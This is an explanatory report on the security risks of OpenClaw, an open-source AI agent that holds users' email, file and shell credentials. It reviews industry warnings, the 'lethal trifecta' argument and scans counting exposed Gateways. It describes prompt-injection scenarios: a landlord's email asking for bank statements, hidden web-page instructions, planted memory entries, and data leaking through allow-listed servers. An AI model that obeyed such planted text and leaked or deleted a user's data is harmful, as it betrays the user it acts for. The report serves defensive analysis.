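# Security and safety concerns about OpenClaw's access to users' accounts

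## What OpenClaw is and what it can reach

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on its user's own computer or on a rented server. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a message or running a command, and carries them out through tools, which are functions the surrounding program provides. Users give OpenClaw instructions through a chat app they already have, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, and it works in their email, calendar, files and command line. To do this, it holds their credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let anyone who has them act in an account. OpenClaw spread very fast in late January 2026. Within days, security researchers and companies published warnings about what the agent, or someone who gains control of it, could do with that access, and governments followed.

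### History and names

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the software on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. In the OpenClaw blog post that introduced the present name, he described it as a weekend project that began as "WhatsApp Relay". The name changed to Clawdis in December and to Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. Clawdbot was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change. Steinberger switched to Moltbot on 27 January because lobsters molt and the project's mascot was a lobster. Three days later he settled on OpenClaw because Moltbot had never sounded right to him. The program is therefore called Clawdbot or Moltbot in warnings from the last week of January.

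People usually measure OpenClaw's spread by its stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is a bookmark and does not show that anyone installed the software. Steinberger reported more than 100,000 stars at the time of the last renaming, along with 2 million visitors in one week. On 2 March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks (copies of the code made by other developers). By May, *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 330,000 stars. Part of the early attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened at about the time Clawdbot became Moltbot.

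On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and resell it, and Chinese companies including Tencent and Z.ai soon announced services built on it. The foundation released the current major version, 2.0, on 30 August 2026.

### The difference from a chatbot

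OpenClaw gives an existing language model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, a memory and a set of tools for taking actions. If a chatbot that only returns text drafts a foolish email, the user still has to copy the draft and send it. OpenClaw removes that step, so the model can send the email itself.

Deni Ellis Béchard, who tried the program for the Scientific American article *OpenClaw*, forwarded it some voice memos and asked for transcripts. It downloaded transcription software from GitHub, installed it, and saved the text in a document on his desktop. He then told it to set up whatever it needed to phone him, and his phone rang as he was finishing the article. Béchard didn't pick the software in either case. Other early users had the agent send and summarise email, manage their calendars, and book flights and check in for them.

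### The path of one request

Suppose a user has connected Telegram and a Gmail account to OpenClaw, chosen Claude as the model, and typed into Telegram, "Answer the unread mail from my landlord." According to *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, OpenClaw then takes in the message, assembles a context, calls the model, executes tools and saves the result. Each stage uses a different credential or permission. The storage locations given here are mostly those of late 2026, and a few were different in January, when the first warnings appeared.

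Telegram delivers the message to a bot account that the user has registered. To collect it, OpenClaw needs the bot's token, which is stored in the program's configuration, in an environment variable or in a separate file, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*. For WhatsApp, the credential is a file of session data that keeps an account logged in, stored in OpenClaw's own folder in the user's home directory.

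The message arrives at the Gateway, the long-running process that connects the chat apps, the language model and the tools. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* states that one Gateway on each machine holds all the chat connections. The Gateway checks the sender against the user's rules on who may talk to the agent. The list of approved senders is another file in the same folder. The Gateway also has a web control page. Like the project's other client programs, the page connects with a token or password, which can be stored in the main configuration file. By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

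OpenClaw now assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive. This requires permission to read files on the disk, but no account credential. The context includes the conversation history, loaded from a saved transcript that may contain private messages, output from earlier commands and any password the user once pasted into the chat. It also includes material from persistent memory, the files that the agent keeps between sessions. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes these as plain text files in the agent's workspace folder: one for the user's preferences, one for lasting facts and decisions, and dated notes for each day. The agent writes these files itself. The model retains only what is saved to disk, and anything in the long-term file remains part of the context in later sessions until somebody removes it.

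The third ingredient is the agent's skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell the agent how to do a task. Users can write their own, and they or their agents can install other people's from ClawHub, the project's public registry. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills as packages with broad access to the local system. Some skills need a key for an outside service, and OpenClaw places that key in the running process for the length of the request. Users can restrict which skills an agent sees, but OpenClaw's *Skills* warns that this does not limit the command line. An agent that has lost its mail skill but can still run commands may be able to reach the mailbox anyway.

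The Gateway sends the whole package to the model's provider, here Anthropic, together with the user's key or login for that provider. With a hosted model, text from the user's mailbox therefore leaves the machine, even though OpenClaw runs locally. The program now keeps these model credentials in a database file for each agent; older installations used a plain-text JSON file. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, rated storing tokens and keys in unencrypted JSON files a critical threat, because an attacker who could read the disk could read them all. OpenClaw's maintainers advise users to assume that anything in its folder may contain secrets, and to encrypt the disk.

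The model returns either text for the user or a tool call, a structured request that freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, paraphrases as "I want to run this specific tool with these specific parameters." In the landlord example, the model first returns a tool call to search the mailbox. The search command is listed in OpenClaw's *gog* (2026), a skill for working in a Google account that was already in the project's code on 4 January. OpenClaw checks that the request has the right form and, in the default setup, runs the command on the Gateway's machine without asking for approval. The command has all the rights of the operating-system account that started the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as an intentional choice for a single trusted user.

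A sandbox, which limits the files, networks and commands a program can reach, would narrow those rights. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, OpenClaw can run its tools inside a sandbox while the Gateway stays outside. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that this feature is off by default. Using it is also less convenient, because the standard container has no network connection and a mail command inside it could not reach Google until the user opened one.

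Outside a sandbox, the command starts gogcli (2026), a separate command-line program, also by Steinberger, that operates Google accounts and accesses the user's mail. Gogcli uses an OAuth refresh token, which Google issues after the user clicks through a consent screen and which lets the program repeatedly obtain new access without a password. It keeps the token in the operating system's keychain, or in an encrypted file where no keychain exists. This protects the token better than a plain file would if somebody copied the disk, but it does little against misuse of the agent, because gogcli runs as a child process of the Gateway and fetches the token on the agent's behalf.

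The token's permissions depend on what the user consented to. The setup line in the January skill requested access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts, Sheets and Docs together. By default, the version of 15 January requested full access to Calendar and Drive, and Google's full-mailbox permission for Gmail, which covers reading, sending and permanent deletion. A user could choose read-only access instead, but then the agent could not have answered the landlord. By September 2026, gogcli offered two narrower options for Gmail, one for sending only and one for reading and sending without the right to modify the mailbox.

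The search result goes back to the model. *Debugging gog, the Google CLI behind your OpenClaw agent* describes the skill as a thin layer that calls the commands and returns their output. The model then generates a command to fetch the text of the landlord's message, writes a reply and generates the command to send it. Finally, it returns a line of text for Telegram saying that the job is finished. The user's single order has led to four model calls and three commands, and the landlord has an email from the user's own address. OpenClaw saves the exchange in the transcript, which later requests will draw on.

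### Prompt injection

When the agent opened the landlord's message, the message entered the same context as the user's order and the skill's instructions. A model receives all of these as text. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding text in an email, web page or file so that the model takes it as an instruction from its user. Wang and colleagues call it indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the text in outside material and never talks to the agent. They attribute the risk to agents adding such material to their context without properly separating it from legitimate instructions.

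Suppose the landlord's email also asked for copies of the user's bank statements. A human secretary would probably find that odd and check. A model may do the same, or it may search the user's files and attach what it finds, using only the access it already had for the original task. When Steinberger announced the name OpenClaw, he called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry and advised users to pick strong models and study the project's security guidance.

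### What a typical installation holds

The landlord request used only part of OpenClaw's access. Access varies between installations because users choose which accounts to connect. But the default setup includes command-line and file access, so even a user who connects only a chat app and a model has granted both.

| Access | What the agent can do with it | What grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Search, read, send and delete messages; change filters and forwarding | Google token in the keychain |
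| Calendar | Read, create and change events; answer invitations | The same token |
| Online files and contacts | Download, upload, delete and share documents; edit contacts | The same token |
| Messaging | Read incoming messages and send new ones, as a bot or from a logged-in account | Bot tokens and session files |
| Local files | Read and write whatever the operating-system account can | The account that runs the Gateway |
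| Shell commands | Run programs and install new ones | The account that runs the Gateway |
| Browser | Open pages and act on sites where the browser is logged in | Logins in the browser profile |
| Paired phones and computers | Use the camera, record the screen, read the location | Approval of the device by the user |

One kind of access can also lead to another. A command can read a file that holds the key to another service. Many websites also let users reset their passwords by email, so control of a mailbox often gives control of accounts that the user never connected to OpenClaw.

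### Terms for reported flaws

People who find a weakness in software such as OpenClaw usually report it to the developers before making it public. A security advisory is such a report, which the project then publishes or closes. A published flaw may also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that people can refer to it unambiguously. Not every advisory has a CVE, and counts of the two for the same project can differ widely.

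Many entries carry a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score is based on a fixed set of questions about how easy an attack would be and how far it would compromise data or the running system. The questions about ease include whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether the attack needs a login or some action by the victim. Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. The score does not reflect whether anyone has attempted an attack.

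## Warnings argued from the design

Most of the earliest warnings about OpenClaw came from people who listed what the agent reads, what it can reach and what it can do, then worked out how an attacker could exploit the combination. This kind of argument can show that an attack is possible, but finding out how often it would succeed takes tests.

### Who warned, and when

Chang, Narajala and Habler published *Personal AI Agents like OpenClaw Are a Security Nightmare* on the blog of Cisco, the network equipment company, in January 2026. They called OpenClaw groundbreaking in its capabilities and "an absolute nightmare" for security. It can run shell commands and change files, so a bad configuration or a malicious skill can do real damage. It had reportedly leaked keys and passwords in plain text. Its links to messaging apps also give attackers a way to reach it. They ran one malicious skill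 as an illustration, but their main complaint was about the design, in which security was optional and "not built in".

On 29 January 2026, Palo Alto Networks described risks in ordinary uses of the agent in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. If a user asks the agent to research a topic and write a social media post, a web page with hidden instructions could lead it to publish the user's secrets in the post. If it reads Telegram messages, it treats a link from a stranger the same as one from family. The company found no enforceable boundary between untrusted material and the agent's most powerful tools, and thought OpenClaw was not designed for use in companies. It overstated one point, because the agent has root access to the file system only if a root account started it.

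Ullrich (2026) wrote *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)* for SANS, a security training organisation, on 3 February. He attributed the program's fame more to "a stream of security oversights in its design" than to its features, which other agent frameworks shared. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, from the same month, was more measured and judged the tool unsuitable for casual use.

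Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), published on 19 February, gave the most detailed advice. Microsoft told organisations to treat the program as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and to keep it off ordinary personal and work computers. Anyone who had to evaluate it should use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, create accounts solely for the agent, give it no sensitive data, and expect to wipe and rebuild the installation regularly. Microsoft recommended rebuilding because an attacker might leave no malware behind. An attacker who obtains the agent's tokens can act through the connected services' normal interfaces, where the activity looks like legitimate automation, and can keep control by changing a scheduled task or a saved permission.

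These companies sell security products. Cisco's post introduced a scanner for skills, and Cisco later released DefenseClaw, a layer of controls for OpenClaw. Trend Micro's article ends by presenting the company's own platform, and Microsoft's advice includes a table of Microsoft tools. These commercial interests are a reason to discount some of the companies' wording, but they matter less for the facts about OpenClaw's access, which the project's own documentation also describes.

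Warnings also came from inside the project. In January, OpenClaw's documentation stated that prompt injection "is not solved", even with strong standing instructions to the model. At about the time the project passed 100,000 stars, a leading maintainer known as Shadow wrote on its Discord server that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't understand how to run a command line, as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network*. Meanwhile, hosting companies were letting people install OpenClaw without that skill, but weren't making it easier for them to judge what they had installed. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) listed one-click installs from Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud in February.

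### The three-condition argument

The argument behind most of these warnings is older than OpenClaw. It comes from Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), a blog post of 16 June 2025 by a British programmer who was one of the people to coin the term prompt injection. The "lethal trifecta" is a set of three capabilities that are dangerous when one agent has them all. Applied to OpenClaw, the argument runs as follows:

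1. The agent reads untrusted content, meaning anything a stranger can write, such as incoming email, web pages and other people's skills.
2. The agent can reach private data, such as the mailbox, local files and stored credentials.
3. The agent can send data out, by email, by chat message or by a request to a website.
4. The model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the material it reads.
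5. Therefore, a stranger who gets text in front of the agent may be able to make it send them private data.

Willison lists only the capabilities as conditions and assumes the model's weakness. A single tool can provide all of them. In the landlord example, the mailbox holds private messages, anyone who knows the address can send text to it, and the agent can send messages from it.

Nobody seriously denies that OpenClaw has the three capabilities when connected to email, so most of the dispute is about how vulnerable the model is to planted instructions. Newer models resist them much better than older ones. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites success rates of around 1% for attacks on some of them, and Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reported that 6,000 hostile emails failed to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent. Willison, in *30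 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running page of his blog, answers that even 99% protection is a failing grade in security, since an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. His reply preserves the conclusion as long as the failure rate is above zero, but the rate still matters to someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox.

The argument also covers only data theft. Microsoft listed two further risks, that an attacker could alter the agent's memory or take over the computer. To delete a mailbox on a stranger's orders, an agent has to read the order and have permission to delete the mailbox, but it doesn't have to send any data out.

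### What persistent memory adds

Palo Alto Networks proposed persistent memory as a fourth capability. If the agent saves planted text to its memory files, the instruction can stay there until conditions suit an attack. An instruction can also arrive in several pieces, each harmless until the agent has them all in its context. In Palo Alto's example, a forwarded "Good morning" message contains hidden instructions that are still available to the agent a week later. The company traced the weakness to OpenClaw's memory, which does not distinguish text from a web page from text the user wrote, and keeps both indefinitely.

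The attack works without memory, and Palo Alto itself also described memory as an accelerant. But memory defeats a defence based on timing. A careful user might let the agent browse the web only while the mailbox is disconnected, so that the agent never has all three capabilities at once. Anything the agent saved while browsing would still be there when the user reconnected the mailbox. A delayed attack is also harder to trace, because the user has to connect today's odd behaviour with a message from last week. Palo Alto argued all this without demonstrating a delayed attack. Microsoft came to a similar view of the danger and advised users to regularly check the agent's saved instructions for rules they had not written.

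### Removing one condition at a time

Willison recommends avoiding the combination, but each way of doing so takes away something people install OpenClaw for.

Without untrusted content, the agent could not open mail from other people, search the web or use a skill that its owner had not checked. The landlord request would be impossible, and the user would have an assistant only for their own notes and files. According to OpenClaw, emails, web pages and attachments can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. As a compromise, the project suggests having a separate "reader" agent without tools summarise outside material for the main agent. This keeps most of the usefulness but complicates the setup, and the summary could still repeat a planted instruction.

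Microsoft's advice amounts to removing the private data. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* similarly recommends a disposable sandbox with nothing sensitive in it. Such an agent can research and write code, but it can't answer its owner's mail or manage their real calendar. Many early users bought a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, just for OpenClaw, so that the agent could not damage their main machine. But Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, pointed out on 30 January that they were still connecting it to their private email. The separate computer protects the files on the main one, but not a mailbox on Google's servers that the agent can open with a token on the new machine.

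Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict. He praised ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, because it limits outgoing network requests by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Planted text can still distort an answer in that mode, and OpenAI's head of security acknowledged that the mode removes some functionality. OpenClaw would lose more. Its user would have to give up sending email and posting messages, and also cut the command line off from the network, because a command can contact a website without any mail tool. Read-only access to Gmail therefore blocks only one way of sending data out, while blocking the network entirely would also stop the agent from fetching mail.

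A list of permitted destinations restricts an agent less but is difficult to get right. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could get files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, through Anthropic's own servers, which were on the permitted list. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul had found a gap in the rules for Claude's web-fetching tool and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

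The user could also keep all three capabilities and approve each sensitive action by hand. Trend Micro noted that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's hosted agent, typically asks before it sends an email and refuses to make bank transfers, while OpenClaw enforces no such check. Manual approval prevents the agent from working unattended, and people often approve actions they should refuse. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that it said would have blocked 89% of those requests, so it stood to benefit from showing that people did worse. Even so, manual approval is a weak substitute for removing a capability when most people approve dangerous requests.

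### Disagreements about what is new and what is urgent

Trend Micro concluded that OpenClaw "doesn't introduce new categories of risk but rather amplifies existing ones". It compared OpenClaw with ChatGPT Agent, using its December 2024 framework for rating digital assistants. The two were similar in most respects, and OpenClaw scored lower on conversation and on handling images and sound. The differences that worried the company were OpenClaw's freedom to act without approval, its long memory, its contact with other agents and the payments a user could authorise. From the similarities, it concluded that perfect configuration and complete patching would make an attack harder but would not remove the basic risk, which comes from giving an unpredictable system broad permissions.

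Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune (2026) that the concerns were "classic" ones about who has permission to do what. According to Fortune, one difference is that OpenClaw itself decides when to use its skills and how to combine them, so a small permissions mistake can grow into a serious one.

Palo Alto and Trend Micro disagree less than Palo Alto's talk of a fourth capability suggests, since both say that memory amplifies dangers other agents share. Trend Micro's comparison also gives some grounds for optimism, because if ChatGPT Agent belongs to the same category of risk and still asks before sending an email, the category does not determine how dangerous an agent is by default.

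Another dispute is over which risk is most urgent. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, which accompanied a scan for installations open to the internet, says that "the immediate risk is not autonomy, but access and exposed infrastructure". An attacker who takes over an exposed Gateway can reach everything the agent can, without having to trick the model. Jeremy Turner, the company's head of threat intelligence, compared installing the agent to hiring somebody and giving them all the data on the system.

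SecurityScorecard was responding to dramatic stories about agents plotting among themselves. Its claim is compatible with Willison's argument, and both depend on how much the agent can reach, but the remedies differ. A patch or a firewall can block a direct attack on the Gateway, but neither would stop the landlord's email. SecurityScorecard may well be right about urgency, because a working exploit against an open Gateway can be repeated, while a planted instruction works only if the model follows it.

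### The project's trust model

The project answers many warnings by referring to its trust model, which sets out who is trusted and therefore which behaviour counts as a flaw. The model is in SECURITY.md, a file kept with the code that explains what researchers should report. Under what OpenClaw calls its "One-User Trust Model", each agent serves one trusted person. Anyone who can log in to the Gateway or edit its configuration also counts as trusted, and people who do not trust each other should run separate Gateways. By July 2026, OpenClaw had widened the model to include teams whose members trust one another.

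Steinberger defended the approach in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog with figures up to 30 April 2026. He conceded that default settings can't make a program safe if it has tools, plugins and its owner's credentials. But he complained about reports that treated the agent's purpose as a defect, such as reports that it runs commands or that someone who already has the access token can do harm with it. Maintainers can cite the written trust model when they close such reports.

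It also answers some of the more serious warnings. If colleagues share an agent and one of them uses it to read another's files, they have set it up in a way the project advises against. The project thus largely agrees with Palo Alto's doubts about company use, at least where employees who should not see each other's data share one Gateway. Exposure to the public internet is also outside the scope of SECURITY.md. The Gateway accepts only local connections by default, although OpenClaw's *Security* lists container images as an exception. This makes owners responsible for an exposed Gateway, but it does little to help those who expose one by mistake.

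Cisco's charge that security is optional is only partly right. By default, most chat channels protect the user by giving an unknown sender a pairing code and not passing the message to the agent. But the user has to turn on the sandbox and command approval, as described earlier. The project's pages conflict about approval, since OpenClaw's security programme lists a default under which the agent must ask before running a command that isn't on an approved list.

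None of this addresses prompt injection, because the trust model classifies people as trusted or untrusted, and an attacker can inject instructions without logging in. The landlord has no access to the Gateway and has never messaged the agent. His email reaches the model because the one trusted user asked for it, and the agent then acts with that user's authority. This can happen even when a deployment follows the project's rule of one trusted person per agent, as the one in the example does.

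One version of OpenClaw's SECURITY.md puts all prompt injection out of scope, while another excludes only attacks that don't get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since no patch to OpenClaw can make a language model separate instructions by their source. The security programme still lists prompt injection among attack patterns that "aren't theoretical". SECURITY.md also excludes reports that require write access to the memory files, because anyone with that access already counts as trusted. In Palo Alto's scenario, however, the attacker doesn't need that access, because the agent writes to the files itself after reading the attacker's text.

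The project's design principles are stricter than its rules for reports. OpenClaw tells users to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated". An advisory in OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, applies the same principle. Versions before 2026.4.23 did not adequately restrict which settings an agent could change on its own Gateway. The maintainers rated the flaw as high severity because the model is "not a trusted principal", and they now let the agent change only a short list of harmless settings.

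An agent's misbehaviour can therefore count as a flaw in OpenClaw if it crosses a barrier the software is supposed to enforce. A default installation has few such barriers between the model and the user's mail. The owner can add some by turning on the sandbox, requiring approval for commands, or sending outside mail to a reader agent with no tools. Each of these requires understanding and changing the configuration, which is hardest for the people Shadow told not to install the program.

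## Internet scans for exposed installations

On 23 January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln searched a public index of internet-connected devices for OpenClaw's control page, then labeled Clawdbot, and found hundreds of copies. According to the security blog HackingPassion, eight were completely open, so any visitor could run commands and read the configuration, while others had working protection.

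Krebs on Security (2026) quoted O'Reilly as saying that a stranger could use such a page to copy the agent's credentials and months of chat history, and to write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. Because messages pass through the agent, O'Reilly said, the stranger could also hide or alter some before the owner saw them.

Reports soon gave different figures for the number of exposed control pages. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, wrote of "hundreds", as did Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*. HackingPassion reported more than 1,800. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* put the number at more than 900, "many of which had no authentication". An alert from the University of Hong Kong's IT department, HKU ITS's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and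 Private Chats Vulnerable*, used the same number but described "900+ unauthenticated instances", although the count covered all publicly reachable pages, including any that required authentication.

### What a scan can see

A scanning company sends short requests to public internet addresses and stores the replies. OpenClaw's control page has a distinctive title and icon, so the company can search its stored replies for either. Some companies also compare the page's text, headers or encryption certificate with those of known installations.

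A match in a scan shows that a Gateway, or a proxy in front of one, responded to a request from the internet. It doesn't show that an outsider could get past the login, or which accounts the agent could use, so an installation with no email account looks the same as one with access to everything its owner uses for work.

The totals also depend on what a company counts. One address can produce several matches if the same Gateway replies on more than one port (a numbered entry point on a machine). A rented server can change address and be counted twice, and a two-week total includes servers that ran for only an afternoon. Scans also miss installations, such as those behind a private network or on a port the company didn't check.

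### The first counts

Censys, which runs a search engine for internet-connected machines, searched for pages with the project's two older names and so missed those that already had the new one. Its *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of matching pages rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, ending on 31 January. Most of the pages were reachable but required a token before a visitor could see or do anything. The United States had the most pages, followed by China and Singapore. At least 30% appeared to run on Alibaba Cloud, although Censys warned that its view of the internet probably affected that share.

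Three days later, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, reported about 17,500 installations under all three names. Only 47.3% used OpenClaw's default port, and nearly all the rest used the standard ports for websites. In a sample of 2,500 addresses, 98.6% belonged to cloud and hosting companies, which suggests that most owners had deliberately set up a server. Hunt.io also said every installation was vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw's code. That claim deserves less weight because Hunt.io mistook Clawdbot and Moltbot for separate offshoots of OpenClaw, and its description of the flaw conflicts with the project's own advisory.

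Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, instead probed the default port across the whole internet every day from 27 January to 8 February, as Cruz describes in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. It found more than 30,000 distinct installations over the 13 days. This total is cumulative, so fewer were online on any one day. But if Hunt.io's port figures were typical, Bitsight's probe missed about half of the installations.

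Cruz traced most of the installations to the technology sector, which includes hosting companies and their customers. Some belonged to organisations in healthcare, finance, insurance and government. He also showed that a supposed map of OpenClaw installations, which had spread widely in the first days, was a map of terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### SecurityScorecard's figures

SecurityScorecard's scan, published on 9 February, produced the numbers that are most quoted and hardest to interpret. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* reports that a search by page title found 24,034 installations, and a search by icon raised the total to 40,214. Of these, 23,505 showed an active control page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 installations were on 28,663 addresses.

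The company also ran a public dashboard that it updated every 15 minutes. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the dashboard's total had passed 135,000 by 12 February. The security company Penligent cites a later reading of more than 220,000. New users may account for some of this growth, but the unit of counting probably matters more. An updated version of SecurityScorecard's article reports 42,900 addresses. It also links 53,300 installations, or 33.8%, to earlier data breaches, which implies a total of about 158,000 installations. If those figures come from the same moment, SecurityScorecard was counting nearly four installations for each address, and the 135,000 total does not represent 135,000 separate machines.

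The article's list of hosting companies is another reason for caution. The companies' totals add up to about 156% of the addresses the article covers, so some addresses must appear under more than one company.

The reported share of vulnerable installations also changed between versions. The updated article lists 15,200 of 42,900 addresses (35.4%) as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine from elsewhere. The first reports gave a much higher share. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported that 12,812 installations were vulnerable to remote code execution and that 63% of all observed installations were "exploitable".

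But 12,812 is only 45% of 28,663 addresses, and 32% of 40,214 installations. The 63% must be based on a broader definition, which neither SiliconANGLE nor Infosecurity Magazine explained. It may count outdated software. SecurityScorecard found 18,328 control pages under the names Clawdbot or Moltbot, equal to 64% of the 28,663 addresses, though the near match may be a coincidence. An old name is a fair sign of risk, because the release that introduced the name OpenClaw also fixed three serious flaws, but it doesn't show that anyone could take over a particular machine.

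In its breach figures, SecurityScorecard linked an installation to earlier breaches if the organisation hosting it had appeared in records of past breaches. When the host is a large cloud company, such a record reveals very little about one customer's copy of OpenClaw. SiliconANGLE wrongly took the link to mean that some of these environments "had already been compromised".

### From 63,070 to half a million

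The gap between published totals widened in March. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), from the security blog CyberDesserts, reported 63,070 installations in Censys data on 31 March. The search covered only recent scans of four ports, and all but 65 of the results came from the default port. About half of the installations were on the servers of the Chinese cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

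That same month, Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks also used Censys to look up the number during an interview with VentureBeat. According to Claw Times, he recalled about 6,300 installations in the first week and 230,000 the week before the interview, then read out "almost half a million". His total is nearly eight times the one from CyberDesserts, and he doesn't describe his search in the quoted remarks. A search that covered website ports and counted every web address separately would give a larger number, but a doubling within one week looks more like a change in the data or the search than a surge in new installations. The narrower CyberDesserts count is safer to cite, as a minimum for the default port.

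Another popular total, 245,000, comes from reports in May on a group of flaws that the security company Cyera had discovered. The reports added about 65,000 results from the search engine Shodan to about 180,000 from another, ZoomEye. Both engines scan the same internet, so any machine that appears in both is counted twice. If ZoomEye had found every machine that Shodan did, the true total would be 180,000. *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, presents the two numbers as a range instead. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list with 250,586 entries. The list records whether each installation requires a login, but the total does not separate those that do from those that don't.

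| Date in 2026 | Count | Reported by | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Page titles with either of the two older names |
| 3 February | About 17,500 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Page titles with any of the three names, on any port |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz | All installations seen over 13 days on the default port |
| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Icon matches, on 28,663 addresses |
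| 12 February | Over 135,000 | Constantinescu | SecurityScorecard's dashboard, probably with several entries per address |
| March | Almost 500,000 | Claw Times | Maor's live Censys search |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Censys data for four ports |
| May | 65,000 to 180,000 | ThaiCERT | Separate Shodan and ZoomEye results |

### Whether OpenClaw was open by default

Censys and SecurityScorecard disagreed about why so many control pages were exposed to the internet. Censys wrote that the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine by default, and that some owners had chosen to open it. SecurityScorecard wrote that "out of the box" the Gateway listens on every network connection the machine has, and blamed that default for the exposure.

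Both descriptions fit some installations. An anonymous code review, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), compared SecurityScorecard's claims with version 2026.2.6-3. It found that in an ordinary installation, the Gateway listened only locally unless the owner changed the setting. If the owner changed it without setting a password or token, the Gateway would not start. The review favors the project but says older versions may have been more permissive. However, OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026), a documentation page from 22 January, already describes this authentication requirement.

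Docker installations were different because Docker runs a program in a container with its own private network. Even a browser on the same computer cannot reach a Gateway that listens only inside the container, so the project's Docker setup script used the wider setting. OpenClaw documented this early on, and the script still did the same in September 2026. People could also start the Docker image without the script, and the default for doing so changed over time. *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat* records that by March the plain image listened only locally. By October, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a Gateway that detected a container listened on all interfaces unless the owner had chosen otherwise.

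SecurityScorecard was therefore wrong about ordinary installations but right about the Docker script. Even with the wider setting, a stranger can reach the Gateway only if the surrounding network lets traffic through. Owners can easily believe their firewall has closed the port when it hasn't, because traffic to ports that Docker publishes bypasses some of the usual firewall rules.

### How a protected Gateway ended up open

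If the Gateway required a token from outsiders in January, a proxy most likely explains O'Reilly's eight open pages. A proxy is a program that receives web requests and passes them on. Cruz describes owners who wanted to use their agent from anywhere, found that the Gateway rejected outside connections, and put a proxy on the same machine. The Gateway then treated every visitor as a local user, because each request came from the proxy. Before 30 January, an owner could also turn off authentication for local use. If an owner did both, anyone on the internet could control the agent.

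The project closed this route in version 2026.1.29. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), that version removed the option to run without authentication and began treating many proxied connections as remote. By October, the Gateway also rejected requests from a proxy on the same machine unless the owner had configured it.

Cruz found an easier workaround: owners could switch off a check on the visitor's device and rely on the token alone. The Gateway accepted the single letter "a" as a token, which a program that guesses tokens would find almost at once. Later versions reject blank tokens, and their security check warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

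People were looking for these weaknesses. A decoy installation that Cruz cites received its first probes within minutes. On 31 March, CyberDesserts checked data from GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, and found 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's default port. GreyNoise had classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software uses the same port, so some of those scanners may not have been looking for OpenClaw.

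### The claim that 93% had no working login

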